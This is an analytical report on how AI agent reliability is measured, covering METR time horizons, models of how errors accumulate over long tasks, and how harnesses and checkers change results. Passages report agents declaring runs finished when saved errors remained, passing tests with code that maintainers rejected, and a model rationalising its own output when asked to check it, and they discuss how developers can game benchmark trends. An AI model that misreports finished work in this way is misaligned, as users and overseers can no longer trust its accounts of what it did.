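Newcomers can be much slower than insiders. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software repairs. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced insider, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would equal 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. By the same conversion, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would become about 1.3 to 4.8 hours, which overlaps with the two to seven hours estimated from METR's results.

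So Naam's ratios may partly compare two kinds of human hour. This does not prove that the two measures agree, because the 5-to-18-fold difference comes from only a few repairs and may not apply to research at OpenAI. An experienced employee who hands work to a model still gains much less than the benchmark figure suggests, because they would not have needed 27 hours to do it themselves.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

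METR has also found a gap within software engineering, where its benchmarks are strongest. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real tasks from its trial with software developers. Automatic tests check whether code produces the right results, while holistic scoring measures more broadly whether someone could use the work as it stands. METR later reported that the agent performed substantially worse under holistic scoring than under automatic tests. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

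METR found a similar problem with SWE-bench, which grades software repairs by running a project's tests. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that had passed. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, which can make a program harder to change later even if the repair fixes the reported fault.

Such rejections could help explain why 80% horizons look so short in real work. If maintainers rejected half of the passing repairs at every task length, the success rate could never exceed 50%, so no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate, even if the model passed every test. In practice, the rejection rate probably depends on the task. A maintainer may also need only a few minutes to correct a rejected repair, which a binary score still counts as a failure.

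Finished research can contain more serious errors. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, The Rundown AI reports. As in the ledger example, one early mistake had spoiled later work. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts that day.

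### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November update included a few tasks that programs cannot score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The newest models did better on evaluation design. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal interprets the newer rating as a sign of promise that still falls short of work METR could use, which would make it consistent with the finding that no design was useful. These ratings show improvement but not how fast it is, because they can't be converted into a time horizon in hours.

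These tasks are also too few to support a trend, and the human times for METR's new set are mostly estimates. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks that rely heavily on judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

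In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's staff described a similar weakness, criticising agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The interviews don't include a success rate, but they suggest that agents' judgment is improving from a low starting point.

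### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. When a program can check the answers, it can supply these rewards thousands of times. This doesn't work for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. If progress depends mainly on automatic rewards, models should improve more slowly at work that lacks them.

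*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's trend may fail to generalise because most of the tasks in the range it examines were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, which developers already train on heavily. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on more of those tasks, even if it had no interest in METR's results. The range contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change the measurement. METR has since added more tasks and made the set harder, which reduces the small-sample problem but not the overlap with training.

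A similar doubt applies to benchmarks of AI research. METR (2026) warned in July that many benchmark problems do not resemble work at a leading company. An agent might find good solutions to textbook problems but be unable to improve an algorithm that specialists have already optimised. OpenAI's 25% success rate on inference code fits this concern, since teams that serve a model to millions of people have strong reasons to optimise that code. But the post does not show whether this explains the agents' failures.

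Other evidence suggests that gains on checkable tasks partly transfer to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains besides software, though the horizons themselves differed widely, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Models also improved at similar rates on METR's messier and less messy tasks. The rate of unassisted success inside OpenAI doubled in seven months, which is hard to explain if gains on checkable tasks had no effect elsewhere, unless researchers changed what they delegated enough to cause the doubling.

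Most of the evidence for gains comes from tasks whose results can be checked. METR's measurements in other domains rely on benchmarks, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The gains therefore seem to carry over to less familiar and messier technical work, but it is much less certain how well they carry over to choices with no clear right answer.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Real-work horizons could be shorter than benchmark horizons and still double just as often. Naam claims both that they are shorter and that they grow more slowly. The case for shorter horizons is good. The figures from OpenAI and Google are close, METR's reviewers mark agents' work down when they consider it as a whole, and METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Differences in whose hours are counted could explain part, perhaps most, of the gap, but an experienced person delegating ordinary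 work should still expect a shorter horizon than METR's headline figure.

The case for a slower rate depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for March and October, once with a separate steepness, β, for each month and once with the same β for both.

| Steepness of the curve | Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
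| Different in each month | 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Different in each month | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Same in both months | 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Same in both months | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

If the curve fitted to the success rates can have a different steepness each month, the 80% horizon hardly grows, which agrees with Naam. Fitting the same success rates with one steepness for all months makes both horizons double every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's pace. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on METR's data, the shared steepness usually gave better predictions, though that doesn't show that it suits OpenAI's data.

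The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the first method would have given a longer 80% horizon, 28 minutes instead of 16, despite the worse result, because the curve would have been steeper. Success rates measured on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes are much better evidence for an 80% horizon than any extrapolation from longer work.

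Even direct measurements in that range would need careful interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of work inside OpenAI and Google, a small improvement could move the 80% horizon from 10 minutes to 30, and the difference between Google's 9 minutes and OpenAI's 16 may mean very little.

OpenAI's gains do not look slow when measured in percentage points, which do not depend on the curve. Unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points in seven months, or about 39 points a year. By comparison, accuracy in the Princeton study rose by about 23 points a year, and the best models in the survey of text-based job tasks gained 8 to 10. But success rates near 50% have more room to move than very high ones, and OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing tasks. If better choices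 produced half of the increase, agents would still have gained about 20 points a year.

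## Whether errors accumulate at a steady rate over a long task

The success rates from inside OpenAI gave an 80% horizon of 16 or 28 minutes, depending on the assumed shape of the curve. The right shape depends on how errors build up during a task. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute, halving that failure rate doubles the length of task it can complete, and its 50% horizon is enough to calculate its horizon at any other success rate.

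Experiments support a steady error rate only as a rough approximation. Failures often become more likely as a single run gets longer, but the average failure rate across many different tasks can fall over time because models fail at the hardest tasks early, leaving the easier ones. The 50% horizon can therefore be used to estimate the 80% horizon fairly well, but not the 99% horizon.

### The half-life model

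In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in the next minute of a task however far it has got. Minutes here measure how long a human would take to do the work. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, since an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

Let S(t) be the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours. If the failure rate is steady, the chance of getting through a + b hours is the chance of getting through a hours multiplied by the chance of getting through b hours:

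S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

Only an exponential curve declines in this way. The 50% horizon, h, fixes how fast it falls, because S(h) must equal one half:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

Setting S(t) equal to a chosen success rate s gives the horizon at that rate:

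t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

If errors accumulate at a steady rate, a model's 80% horizon should be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord also judged that the exponential curve implied by a steady error rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter fewer.

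The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a steady error rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a steady rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than language models at correcting their earlier mistakes. The data may also combine people of different ability, which would make the overall success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person failed at a steady rate.

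### From errors per step to length of task

The same model works with steps in place of minutes. Setting p^t, the chance of t correct steps in a row, equal to s gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), which rearranges to the formula of Sinha and colleagues:

length at success rate s = ln(s) / ln(p)

To see what happens when errors become rarer, write the error rate per step as e = 1 − p. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, and the formula becomes

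length ≈ −ln(s) / e

Halving e therefore roughly doubles the length, whatever the success rate, even when errors are as common as one step in ten.

If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means one failure per 39 hours or so of human work, on average. If METR's horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that rate would have to fall about tenfold a year. Each halving of the rate would improve accuracy on a single step by less than the one before, so scores on short tasks could level off while the horizon kept growing exponentially.

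### Whether one mistake leads to others

The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't change the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew.

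Models may become less accurate later in a task because the conversation is longer or because it contains more errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, in the largest models as well as the small ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which makes another error more likely when the text is already full of them.

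Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower accuracy. Thinking also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors came at a steady rate, it made about one error every 9,750 steps.

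The result depends on how demanding each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 model family and found that a written counter, which only goes up by one each turn, stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

Agents that use tools have more ways to be misled. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that individual steps in such tasks are hard to judge. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They paused the agent and inserted failed actions and error messages into its history without changing the simulated house. This lowered its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text of the same length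 did.

For newer models, Wang and colleagues have only observational evidence. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without a failed action and 33.3% of runs with at least one failed action. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so the gap does not show how much the failed actions themselves lowered the success rate.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of newer models. The researchers stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, then handed the unfinished task to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The new model had to complete the next few entries, which usually included the wrong one. It got 66% of entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers instead rewrote the history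 to show the correct value as already saved, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still saved and the model had less reason to look for it.

These models could therefore make good use of a visible mistake, but an error that the agent has recorded as a success is more dangerous. In the collection from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their cases, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and 393 of those runs contained such an error. Thinking may stop a model from imitating its past mistakes, but it does not undo their effects, such as a payment missing from the ledger.

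### Failure rates that rise with length

Three 2026 studies used artificial tasks in which a program can check every step. One of them, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), tested nine models on tasks such as tracking account balances and following a hidden chain of links. For each of 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal fit three curves to the decline in success: a geometric curve (the p^t law), a sudden drop at some threshold, and a straight line. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations.

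The geometric law, which assumes a steady error rate, fits best of the three shapes, but two models declined faster than it predicts on the hidden-chain task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps and 87% of the time with eight. Under the law, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the model should have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27% over the same doubling, while the law predicts 45%. The scores are consistent with only 15 runs per length, and the models are old or small.

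Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after an error, so some of this fall may come from single mistakes that made many later steps wrong. When models could see less of their history, success declined faster as tasks got longer. Hiding old turns had helped in the running-total task, but there the model needed only the latest total. An agent doing more complicated work may need information that a shortened history leaves out.

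*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on processing long lists line by line, for example by adding numbers, sorting codes or rearranging tables. The score was the share of lines that were exactly right. As input and output together grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average score fell by 62.8% of its starting value. The score of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%. A steady error rate would have left the scores unchanged, so the models made errors at a higher rate on longer lists.

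Accuracy depended heavily on the type of operation. At the greatest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash still got 96% of lines right on arithmetic but only 26% on tables. When sorting codes, models often produced correctly sorted lists of the wrong codes, which suggests that they understood the task but had lost their place. Scoring made accuracy look worse than it was when lines were unnumbered, because one skipped line put all the later ones out of position. The models had thinking switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

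*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which models with thinking on were still less likely to get the same steps right when the task was longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model did each chain eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. Across 100 chains, it got the first 24 steps right in 87% of the short runs and 72% of the long ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, when the chains grew from 48 steps to 96.

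Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, though these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task. A longer task can therefore make each step harder as well as adding steps. When it does, halving the error rate on a short test may not double the length of task a model can finish.

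### When human time is a poor measure of steps

Longer tasks do not always give an agent more chances to fail. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs, and scored each run by the weighted share of subtasks it completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take at least two hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 over the same range.

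The longest tasks were at least 24 times as long as the shortest. If these scores were success rates and failures came at a steady rate per minute, a score of 0.90 at five minutes would imply 0.08 at two hours, and a score of 0.74 would imply almost zero. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, so an agent that fails near the end still earns most of the points. But partial credit does not explain why scores fell so much with length on one kind of work and hardly changed on the other.

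A likely reason is that an agent's work does not grow in proportion to a person's. Someone merging large spreadsheets needs more time for every extra row, but an agent may write one short program that handles them all. In software, a larger feature usually means more parts that have to fit together. Longer editing chains in DELEGATE-52 did damage documents more, but those chains grew by adding successive edits, each of which could spoil the next. A failure rate per human hour therefore depends on both the model and the kind of work, so a rate measured on software will not carry over to bookkeeping.

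Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and calls tools in a disorganised way. An agent's failure rate changes once a meltdown begins. The strongest of the ten models had meltdowns in up to 19% of its runs.

### Why averages can show the opposite

By early 2026 Ord no longer believed in a steady rate, but for a different reason. In February, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that a more flexible curve fitted METR's data better:

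S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how a component's failure rate changes with age. When k is 1, the failure rate is steady and the curve matches the half-life model. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, and k had changed little as models improved. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

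Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate on four-hour tasks is 45%. If it failed at the same steady rate on all tasks, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 20%. Instead the average is 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is steady on every task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

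The same effect can make an average rate misleading in a forecast. Mittal reports a mean success rate per step of 0.61 and projects success of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. A single rate of 0.61 would give only 2% at eight steps, but an average over tasks with very different rates could produce projections like Mittal's.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If failures come at a steady rate, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a comparable two-hour task once. If failures become rarer during a task, completing the two-hour task is more likely, because a model is less likely to fail in its second hour than in the first hour of a new run. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no good evidence that failures become rarer. In the main analysis of the newer task set, nine of the ten models with the longest horizons seemed to fail more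 often as tasks went on, but none of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The test also assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, which Zhao's experiment with chains of calculations contradicts. If long tasks are harder from the start, the test can wrongly suggest that failures become more frequent during a task. METR's data therefore don't show whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays steady or rises.

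### Editing runs of 100 steps

Laban and colleagues extended some of their document-editing tests from 20 edits to 100, and these longest runs show how large the gap between a steady rate and an average can become. The table compares the reconstruction scores with those expected if the rate from the first 20 edits had held steady.

| Edits | GPT-5.4, measured | GPT-5.4, steady rate | GPT-4.1, measured | GPT-4.1, steady rate |
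|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| 40 | 66.8% | 53.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| 60 | 62.9% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 12.0% |
| 80 | 62.0% | 28.2% | 35.6% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 20.6% | 33.3% | 2.9% |

GPT-5.4's loss of content slowed over 100 edits but did not stop. It kept 58.7% of the content, whereas a steady rate of loss would have left 21%.

Differences between documents explain part of this. Documents that are difficult for a model lose much of their content early, and those still largely intact are mostly easier. Repetition is another likely cause. The longer runs repeated the same few kinds of edit, and a model that has handled an edit correctly once will probably do so again.

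Critical failures are the sudden large losses that cause most of the damage, and their timing gives some idea of which matters more. The next table shows, for the 20-edit runs, the chance that a document with no critical failure so far had one in the next edit and its reversal.

| Edits | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 3 to 6 | 17.5% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
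| 7 to 10 | 14.2% | 9.3% | 6.3% |
| 11 to 14 | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 15 to 20 | 7.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |

For the first ten edits, when every edit was new, the error rate was roughly steady for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell by about a third for GPT-5.4. It dropped for all three over the next ten, as edits began to repeat, so repetition probably explains much of the slowdown. A treasurer who keeps asking for new kinds of change will probably see losses closer to the steady-rate prediction than the 100-edit averages are.

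Each edit also took place in a fresh session, so the models never saw a conversation full of their own mistakes. An agent that works through 100 edits in one session could do worse.

### Converting a 27-hour horizon

METR's longest 50% horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours. If errors accumulate at a steady rate, the corresponding horizons are 8.7 hours at an 80% success rate and 23 minutes at 99%.

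A logistic curve gives shorter times than a steady error rate does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 for its main task set, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). At the 50% horizon, the odds of failure are 1 to 1. An 80% success rate requires odds of 1 to 4, which means halving the task length 2.3 times (ln(4)/0.6). The 80% horizon is then about one fifth of the 50% horizon, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. A 99% success rate requires odds of 1 to 99, which means halving the length 7.7 times, to about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

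| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady failure rate | 8.7 h | 4.1 h | 23 min |
| Logistic, 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% one | 5.4 h | 2.1 h | 8 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 h | 1.2 h | 1.4 min |
| Logistic, same ratio as METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 h | 25 min | 16 sec |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about four, and the 99% horizons by a factor of almost 90. Better fits to the existing data won't settle the matter. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he considers the true 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

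All the 99% figures also come from extending a curve to tasks much shorter than the ones that determined its position. All of them are under half an hour, and because METR's tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in the estimated success rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

### Why no one has measured the 99% horizon

A direct measurement would need many short tasks. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, since a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would still pass all 299 about 5% of the time (0.99^299). METR similarly estimates that each band of task length needs 300 tasks, but its whole set has only 228. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon with the original 170 tasks.

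Running the same tasks more often would not solve the problem, because agents often get the same result every time on a given task. Ten runs of one task therefore reveal much less than single runs of ten different tasks. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them accurately.

Faulty tasks would cause even more trouble. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or an impossible instruction, a perfect model scores 99%, and a model that fails one sound task in 200 misses the 99% standard at every task length. The same faults would hardly change the 50% horizon.

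A company that wants to delegate one recurring job needs only about 300 past examples of that job with answers it trusts, rather than a horizon that covers all kinds of work.

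## How much tools, checking and repeated attempts add to a better model

People rarely use a language model on its own. The harness and any program or second model that checks the work also affect the result. The model accounts for most of the difference between coding agents when the models differ widely in ability, but the harness can matter much more when the models were released a few weeks apart. A checker that caught and fixed nine in ten errors would let an agent finish tasks about ten times as long, but few kinds of work have a checker that good.

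### Basic tools made document editing worse

In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, models had no tools and wrote out every edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the harness, even though tools should reduce the risk of accidental changes by letting a model alter one line and leave the rest alone.

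| Model | Score after 20 edits without tools | With tools | Difference in points | Edits made by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | −9.1 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | −8.4 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | −2.7 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | −3.2 | 45% |

Laban and colleagues give two explanations. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and read two to five times as much text as without tools, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate. The edits also require an understanding of the document, so a short program can't do them alone, and even with tools the models rewrote many files directly, without code.

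Tools did let GPT-5.4 choose what to read, and it opened only 16% of the irrelevant files. Removing those files had raised its score by 6 points in the version without tools, so something about working through this harness probably lowered its score by more than the 3 points in the table. Most of the harm came in the first two edits, after which it was already 5 points behind. Over the next 18 edits, it lost slightly less content with tools than without.

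The newer models used the same harness better. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the score rose by 22 points without tools and by 28 with them. Microsoft cautions that this simplified harness does not represent commercial systems optimised for a particular workflow. The experiment therefore shows that adding tools doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it doesn't show how much good tools can help.

### Better harnesses for office files

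*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested stronger harnesses on similar work. It gave agents 210 jobs on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program then checked whether the agent had made the requested changes in each file and left specified parts alone.

| Harness | What the model can do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocTools | call a fixed set of document functions | 11.9% | 13.8% |
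| Terminus-2 | type commands into a computer's command line | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Codex | write and run its own scripts | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| Codex with instructions for each file type | the same, with written guidance | 66.2% | 67.1% |

GPT-5.4's pass rate was 54 points higher in the best harness than in the worst, DocTools. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the same harness added between 1 and 7 points. This comparison overstates the harness's importance relative to the model's, because DocTools is very restrictive and the two models came out only about a month apart. Still, GPT-5.4 in Codex did better than GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2.

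A harness also has to suit the model. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, passed 47.6% of the jobs in Terminus-2 but only 24.8% in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models.

Long work was still hard even with good harnesses. Averaged over all the harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of jobs that needed a single edit and 23.7% of those that drew on several documents. The most common failure was accepting a file that looked right without checking its underlying contents, such as a spreadsheet cell that held a typed number where the job required a formula. *DocOps* has no chains of 20 edits, so it can't show how much Codex would have helped in DELEGATE-52.

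### The model's share of the gain

Chen and colleagues list separating the effects of the model and the harness as an open measurement problem. One difficulty is that developers usually test a model in only one harness. Of the 111 models with public results on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, 93 appear in a single harness, so nobody can tell how much of a good score comes from the model and how much from the harness.

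*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) examined the 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlap. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of contributions from the model, the harness and that particular pair. Differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, harnesses for 14% and pairs for 5%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten models and ten harnesses. The model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%, and the harness's from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the estimates were 88% for the model and 8% for the harness.

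Other comparisons suggest the harness matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for reproducing scientific papers but 0.15 for a web-browsing test, where changing the harness could change which model came first.

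These results are compatible, because the share of variation in scores attributed to the model or the harness depends on how much each varies in the sample. Bulut's sample includes models as old as GPT-4o, so the models differ widely. In a sample of neighbouring releases, the harness would account for a larger share. Better models are probably the main cause of long-run improvement, but a gain of a few points between two releases is weak evidence of a better model unless both ran in the same harness.

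### How checking slows the build-up of errors

A checker can change how fast errors accumulate without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model makes an error on a share e of its steps. If a checker catches a share d of those errors and triggers a correct redo before the next step begins, the error rate per step falls to

e(1 − d)

The table shows the effect when e is 1%.

| Share of errors caught and fixed | Error rate per step | Chance that 100 steps are all correct | Steps at a 50% chance of no errors |
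|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 15% | 0.85% | 43% | 81 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Catching and fixing 90% of errors lets a model complete a chain of steps ten times as long at the same success rate. That is 3.3 doublings, which would take about a year of model improvement at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

Real checkers vary widely. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluated a spreadsheet agent sold by Leni, the author's company. After each job, the system recalculated the whole spreadsheet and a small model compared the values with the instructions. This checker caught 8 of 40 faulty spreadsheets, and the agent repaired 6 of those. That added 1.5 points to the agent's score, while better prompts and a better harness had added 9.5. A checker that did as well on each step of a longer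 task would have a d of 15%.

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a much better checker for the numbers in research papers written by AI agents. For each number, the agent also writes a short program that recalculates it from the raw data. The harness runs that program after every edit and reports any mismatch. To compare ways of using the checker, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and asked an agent to revise the papers.

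| How the agent's numbers were checked | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the auditor's own |
| Automatic check after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |

The same checker removed every planted error when it ran automatically, but was almost useless when Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent in the table, had to remember to run it. With the checker optional, Sonnet left about half of the errors, while Opus 5.5 left none but took several times as many turns.

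About 4% of the numbers that agents added were wrong. The checker caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found in a sample. If a paper had 50 such numbers, errors were independent, and the agent fixed every error the checker caught, all 50 would be right 78% of the time with the checker and 13% of the time without it.

A checker can do harm too, if it flags correct work and the agent then breaks it. Dastidar gives a formula that includes this risk:

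new success rate per step = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the original success rate, c is the share of errors the checker catches, and r is the share of those that the agent repairs. The checker wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and the agent damages a share b of those. In the simpler formula, d equals c × r, and there are no false alarms.

When p is 99%, correct steps outnumber errors 99 to 1, so even rare false alarms can cancel the gains from checking. Suppose an agent using a checker repairs 90% of its errors, but the checker also flags 2% of correct steps and the agent makes half of those wrong. The error rate then rises from 1% to 1.09%. The spreadsheet checker raised no false alarms on 357 correct files. The number checker flagged about 12% of correct numbers in the sample, but in the revision experiment its automatic feedback led to no recorded case of a correct number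 becoming wrong.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

The arithmetic assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. A second copy of the model is a convenient checker, but it may misinterpret a task in the same way as the first and so miss the resulting errors.

Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, half through slips, such as a mistyped amount, and half through misreading the instruction. A second copy checking its work catches 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings. That removes 45% of all errors and raises the chance of 100 correct steps from 37% to 58%. A third copy that also misses every misreading raises the chance only to 60%, and more copies could not raise it above 61%. Two checkers that each independently caught 90% of all errors would raise it to 99%.

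The spreadsheet study offers some evidence of this problem. The system rescued six jobs when its usual, separate checker compared the results with the instructions, but only two when the model that had written the spreadsheet did so. Dastidar suggests that the model tended to rationalise what it had just written. But this was a single run, and the usual checker was also trained for the task, so its independence may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues report more generally that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

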